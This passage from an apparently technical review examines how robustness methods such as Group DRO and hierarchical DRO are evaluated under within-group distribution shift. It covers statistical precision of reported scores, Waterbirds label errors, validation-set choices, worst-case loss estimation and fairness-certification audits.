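The best way to make the scores more precise would be to use more test photographs for CelebA and more training runs for the digits and comments. A standard deviation from three runs is also a very rough estimate, and the true value could be half as large or several times larger.

Shen and colleagues report Group DRO's CelebA score as 59.2% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, which can't be right. Three runs on 116 photographs give 348 answers, and the average rounds to 59.2% only if 206 are correct. Since 206 isn't divisible by three, the runs must differ by at least one photograph, or 0.86 points, which makes the standard deviation at least about 0.4. The slip is small, but 0.1 would be a poor estimate of the score's uncertainty even if it were correct, because the sampling error from testing on only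 116 photographs is about 4.6 points, more than forty times as large.

A paired test would use the data better. Both networks classify the same photographs, so the ones that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which network is better. What matters is how the remaining photographs split. A gap of 12.3 points is about 14 photographs, which could come about in very different ways:

| Only hierarchical DRO right | Only Group DRO right | Difference | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
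|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 14 | About 0.1% |
| 34 | 20 | 14 | About 8% |

The second row is close to what one would expect if the two networks made their mistakes independently. Their mistakes probably overlap, since a dark photograph is hard for both, so a paired test would probably show a result stronger than two standard errors. The test is quick to run with the networks' predictions, but neither Jo and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues report one.

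Shen and colleagues' replication found nearly the same gap, 59.2% against 72.4%, which makes it unlikely that Jo and colleagues' result came from lucky training runs or a quirk of their code. But the replication doesn't reduce the sampling error, because both teams tested on the same 116 photographs, which are all the blond men with glasses in CelebA. Reducing it would require new photographs from outside the dataset.

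Taking the minimum over groups also biases the score slightly downward. On the coloured digits, deliberately wrong labels limit accuracy in every group to about 75%, and two of the four test groups have only about 1,000 images. Even a model that read every digit correctly would tend to score slightly below 75% on one group by chance, so its expected worst-group accuracy is closer to 74%. Bi-HDRO's 74.2% is therefore about the best score possible on that dataset.

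### A baseline with correct labels

On Waterbirds, Group DRO at first seemed to benefit from the shift. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.6% on the original dataset and 91.7% on the shifted one, and hierarchical DRO's rose from 90.8% to 93.7%. These increases are surprising because we would expect networks to classify unfamiliar birds less accurately.

The cause was mislabelling in the original dataset, where three landbirds (the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark) are labelled as waterbirds. A network that correctly classifies a towhee in a forest as a landbird is therefore marked wrong in the group "waterbird on land". Jo and colleagues corrected these labels when they built the shifted set, so the two versions differed in their labels as well as their birds. They then corrected the original set too and ran both methods again.

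| Method | Original labels, no shift | Corrected labels, no shift | Corrected labels, shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical DRO | 90.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |

With the right baseline, Group DRO's apparent gain of 1.1 points becomes a loss of 2.4. That loss is uncertain, because the difference between the two Group DRO scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points if the shifted test group has about as many images as the original one (642).

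Jo and colleagues did not repeat this check for LISA, PDE or DFR-Tr, so these methods probably lost more on Waterbirds than reported. If correct labels had raised their original scores by 3.5 points, as they did for Group DRO, LISA would have lost about 14 points instead of 10, and PDE about 9 instead of 6.

The other datasets have a milder version of the problem, because Jo and colleagues took most of the competing methods' unshifted scores from earlier papers but ran the shifted experiments themselves. This matters less when the original score replicates well. Published scores for a well-tuned Group DRO on the original CelebA range from about 86% to 89%, a small spread compared with a 30-point fall. ERM's published scores on the original Waterbirds range from 60.0% to 74.9%, so a 10-point fall between two teams' scores would be little evidence that the shift hurt the method.

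The same method can also receive different labels in different experiments. In one of Yang and colleagues' settings, no method has attribute labels, so Group DRO has to use the classes as its groups and scores 68.3% on CelebA, about 20 points below its usual result. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check which labels each method received.

### What the validation set does to the scores

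Choosing a network by its validation accuracy works badly if the validation set lacks the kind of example that appears in the test set. Suppose two versions both score 73% on upright validation digits, but one scores 70% on sideways test digits and the other 55%. Chance then decides which one the developer keeps, so the test score can differ by 15 points from one run to the next.

Shen and colleagues rotated the validation digits to reduce such jumps. The table gives the standard deviations over three runs before and after this change.

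| Method | Upright validation digits (Jo and colleagues) | Rotated validation digits (Shen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Hierarchical DRO | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| PDE | 11.1 | 7.8 |
| DFR-Tr | 4.9 | 8.3 |

The change seems to have worked for Group DRO and hierarchical DRO. PDE and DFR-Tr still varied by about 8 points, so the validation set can't explain all of the variation. Both methods depend on a random balanced sample, which may be another cause.

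If the validation digits are rotated, however, the score measures how well a method does when the developer already has 2,431 labelled examples of the change. That is the right measure for a hospital that has bought a new scanner and labelled some of its images, but it overstates how well the method would do on a change that nobody has noticed yet.

One could report both scores, choosing the network once on unshifted validation data and once on data that contain the shift. The difference would show how much the score depends on knowing what will change. Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison for missing group labels. Across many networks, they compared several rules for when to stop training with an ideal rule that picks the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set.

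| Rule for stopping | Loss on CelebA | Average loss on six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on the worst class | 5.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Best overall accuracy | 18.6 points | 15.0 points |

The choice of stopping point alone can lower a score by more than the gap between most robust methods. Nobody has published the same comparison for within-group shift.

Choosing a parameter value by its test score can make a method look better than it is. Konti and colleagues tried 11 values of their robustness parameter γ, and in their second experiment they report each method at its best-performing value. If they judged "best" on the test data, their method had 11 chances to do well by luck, while Group DRO, which has no such parameter, had one. The bias is probably small, since their method's scores barely depended on γ in the first experiment.

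### A series of test mixes

A single shifted test set measures accuracy under only one shift. In their second experiment, Konti and colleagues varied the share of people above an education cutoff from 10% to 90%. Each group's accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracies above and below the cutoff, so over any range of mixes it is lowest at one end. Apart from sampling error, worst-group accuracy at any mix in between therefore can't fall below the lower of its values at 10% and 90%. For example, a classifier that scores 61% on its worst group at 10% and 63% at 90% can't score 50% at an even split.

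This guarantee is narrow because it assumes that the people on each side of the education cutoff stay the same. It would not cover a test population in which everyone above the cutoff had a doctorate, or changes in age or occupation that don't come with the change in education.

Konti and colleagues also report the accuracy range, which is the best group's accuracy minus the worst group's. It was about 18 to 22 points for their method across the mixes and about 90 for ERM. The range measures inequality between groups, so it can be misleading on its own. A classifier that is right half the time in every group has a range of zero, and lowering the best group's accuracy narrows the range without improving accuracy for any group.

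### Worst-case loss from data already collected

A developer may not know which mix to test. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, search for the worst one in existing data. The user sorts the variables into three sets:

- Z, whose distribution must stay the same
- W, whose distribution given Z may change
- V, the remaining variables, which depend on W and Z as before

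The user also chooses a fraction f, and the program searches for the fraction f of the data on which the model has the highest average loss. It can select cases only by W and Z, and it must keep the same fraction f of the cases for every value of Z.

Suppose that among patients with the same Z, doctors order a blood test for 10%. The model is wrong for 30% of the tested patients and 5% of the others, so its overall error is 7.5%. The worst quarter of these patients includes all the tested patients, who make up 40% of it, so the error there is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. This is the error to expect at a hospital that orders the test four times as often for otherwise similar patients.

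If Z consists of the label and the attribute that define the groups, the result is a worst-case measure of within-group shift. Subbaswamy and colleagues' main experiment has this form. They evaluated a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, holding demographics and disease status fixed while letting test ordering change. The evaluation data came from 10,000 emergency patients at one hospital, 11% of whom received the test.

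The researchers could check their estimate against a second hospital, which had similar patients and ordered the test for 23% of them. In the first hospital's data, the worst 39% of cases had the same testing rate. The model's estimated accuracy on those cases was close to its real accuracy at the second hospital, well within the 95% interval. Most robustness measures are not checked this well, although this check covers only one model and two hospitals in the same network.

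The method also gives confidence intervals. It predicts the loss of each case with a model fitted to other cases, then corrects the predictions with the observed losses. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate shrinks as 1/√N for N cases, if the fitted models are accurate enough. Estimating a worst case that covers only a small fraction of the cases takes far more data, and smoothing can make the worst case look better than it is by hiding a rare subtype with a high loss.

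The method can't evaluate situations that the data don't contain. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department. In the original CelebA test set, 16 of the 180 blond men wear glasses. An estimate of accuracy on blond men with glasses would rest on those 16 photographs and have a standard error of about 12 points. The validation set of Shifted CelebA has no blond men with glasses, so accuracy on them can't be estimated there.

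A worst case can also be too pessimistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) works through a similar medical example. Without any limits on the shift, the worst case is that doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would do. The paper instead describes the shift by a few parameters, such as changes in the testing rate, and limits how far they can move. The result is more believable, but it covers only the changes that the chosen parameters describe.

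### Auditing small movements inside groups

Reweighting existing cases can't produce new ones. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) lets the cases change, as hierarchical DRO does in training. Its audit measures fairness rather than accuracy, using the difference between two groups in how often the classifier gives a positive answer, for example among people who repaid their loans. The audit finds the largest such difference over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance δ of the data.

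The shift cannot change a person's label or sensitive attribute, so group proportions stay fixed and only the distributions inside the groups can shift. In the simplest version, each person can move by at most δ. Suppose a lender's classifier accepts 40% of one group and 37% of another. Another 5% of the first group are rejected but lie within δ of the decision boundary, and 4% of the second group are accepted but also lie within δ of it. The worst shift moves all of them across the boundary, and the difference in acceptance rates grows from 3 points to 12.

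Other versions limit the total movement, and the program moves data where each unit of movement adds most to the difference. Each group's movement counts toward the limit in proportion to the group's size, so small groups can move further. With the squared distances that Ehyaei and colleagues use in their experiments, a group with 0.9% of the data could move about ten times as far as the whole population.

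Small groups are therefore hard to certify. Ehyaei and colleagues calculate a simple upper limit on the worst-case difference by dividing the share of all people near the boundary by the smaller group's share of the data. If 1% of people are near the boundary and the smaller group is 0.9% of the data, the limit is uninformative because it exceeds 100 points, the largest difference possible. The exact calculation can give a tighter result, but it needs enough data from the small group to estimate how many of its members are near the boundary.

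The audit's finite-sample guarantee is that, with enough data, the worst-case difference around the sample is very likely to be at least as large as the true difference in the population the sample came from. Covering a later shift as well requires adding a small margin to δ, which shrinks as 1/√N. The amount of data needed depends on the number of parameters in the classifier, so it could be very large for a deep network. The guarantee also assumes correct labels, an assumption the original Waterbirds dataset would not meet.

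Even a valid certificate doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the difference between groups is zero when a classifier performs equally badly on both. The certificate also covers only shifts smaller than δ, and the audit provides no way to know whether the next real shift will be that small.

Ehyaei and colleagues tested the audit on applications for home equity loans. They drew 1,000 records, trained a classifier and computed the worst-case difference with δ = 0.01, and repeated this 10,000 times. The worst-case difference usually exceeded the difference in the full dataset, as the theory predicts. But they drew the samples from that same dataset, so the experiment tests protection against sampling error. Testing protection against real within-group shift would require applicants from another year or lender.
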